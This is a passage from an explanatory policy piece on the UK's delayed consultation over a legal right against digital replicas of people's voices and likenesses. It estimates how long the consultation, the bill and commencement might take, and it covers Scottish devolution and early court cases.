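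Only the consultation date is new. The government had used almost the same words about innovation in its March report and again in August. The department did not say whether it supports a personality right. The signatories had asked for legislation "now" and had expected the consultation months earlier.

The consultation does not appear to have opened by 5 December. The department still has time to keep its promise, and it launched the previous consultation a week before Christmas. But it has missed a date before, and missing this one would give campaigners good reason to doubt any new date it sets.

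### From a consultation to a right people can use

The department first has to publish its questions and give people time to answer. It then analyses the responses, and ministers decide whether to legislate. If they do, government lawyers draft a bill, and ministers have to find time for it in a crowded parliamentary programme. Both Houses must debate the bill and agree on its text. After the King approves it, ministers may still need to make regulations to bring it into force before a voice artist could sue under it.

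Recent experience gives a rough idea of how long this might take.

| Stage | Recent example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Copyright and AI, 2024–25 | 10 weeks |
| Government's decision | Report of March 2026 | Nearly 13 months |
| Passage through Parliament | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | About 8 months |
| Bringing the law into force | Offence of creating a sexual deepfake | Nearly 8 months |

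If the consultation opened in mid-December 2026 and every stage took as long as its example, the right would come into force around mid-2029. That estimate includes no time for drafting the bill. The next general election must take place by August 2029, and a bill that has not passed when Parliament dissolves is lost.

The replica consultation could move faster than this, because it covers one subject and ministers already have a lot of evidence. They could save the most time by including draft clauses, so that people could comment on a specific definition of a replica and exception for satire. Another set of open questions would probably produce the same disagreements, and ministers might then need a third consultation on the details.

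Ministers could also add the right to a bill already before Parliament. They did this with the 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, which took effect just over four months after the prime minister announced it. But that rule extended an existing system to material that was already illegal. A new civil right would affect newspapers, film-makers and comedians, and MPs would have less time to examine it if ministers added it as a late amendment. Onwurah's backbench bill on digital twins is unlikely to create the right any sooner.

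The UK Parliament controls intellectual property law for the whole country, so it could extend performers' rights in Scotland without difficulty. A general right to sue over one's likeness might also change Scottish private law, which is mostly the Scottish Parliament's responsibility. Ministers would then normally ask for that parliament's consent.

Even after the law takes effect, someone may have to bring the first case before judges can decide how similar a voice must be to count as a replica, or whether a particular joke is parody. An appeal could take another year or more. Clear definitions in the statute would leave fewer of these questions for the first claimant to pay to settle on everyone else's behalf.
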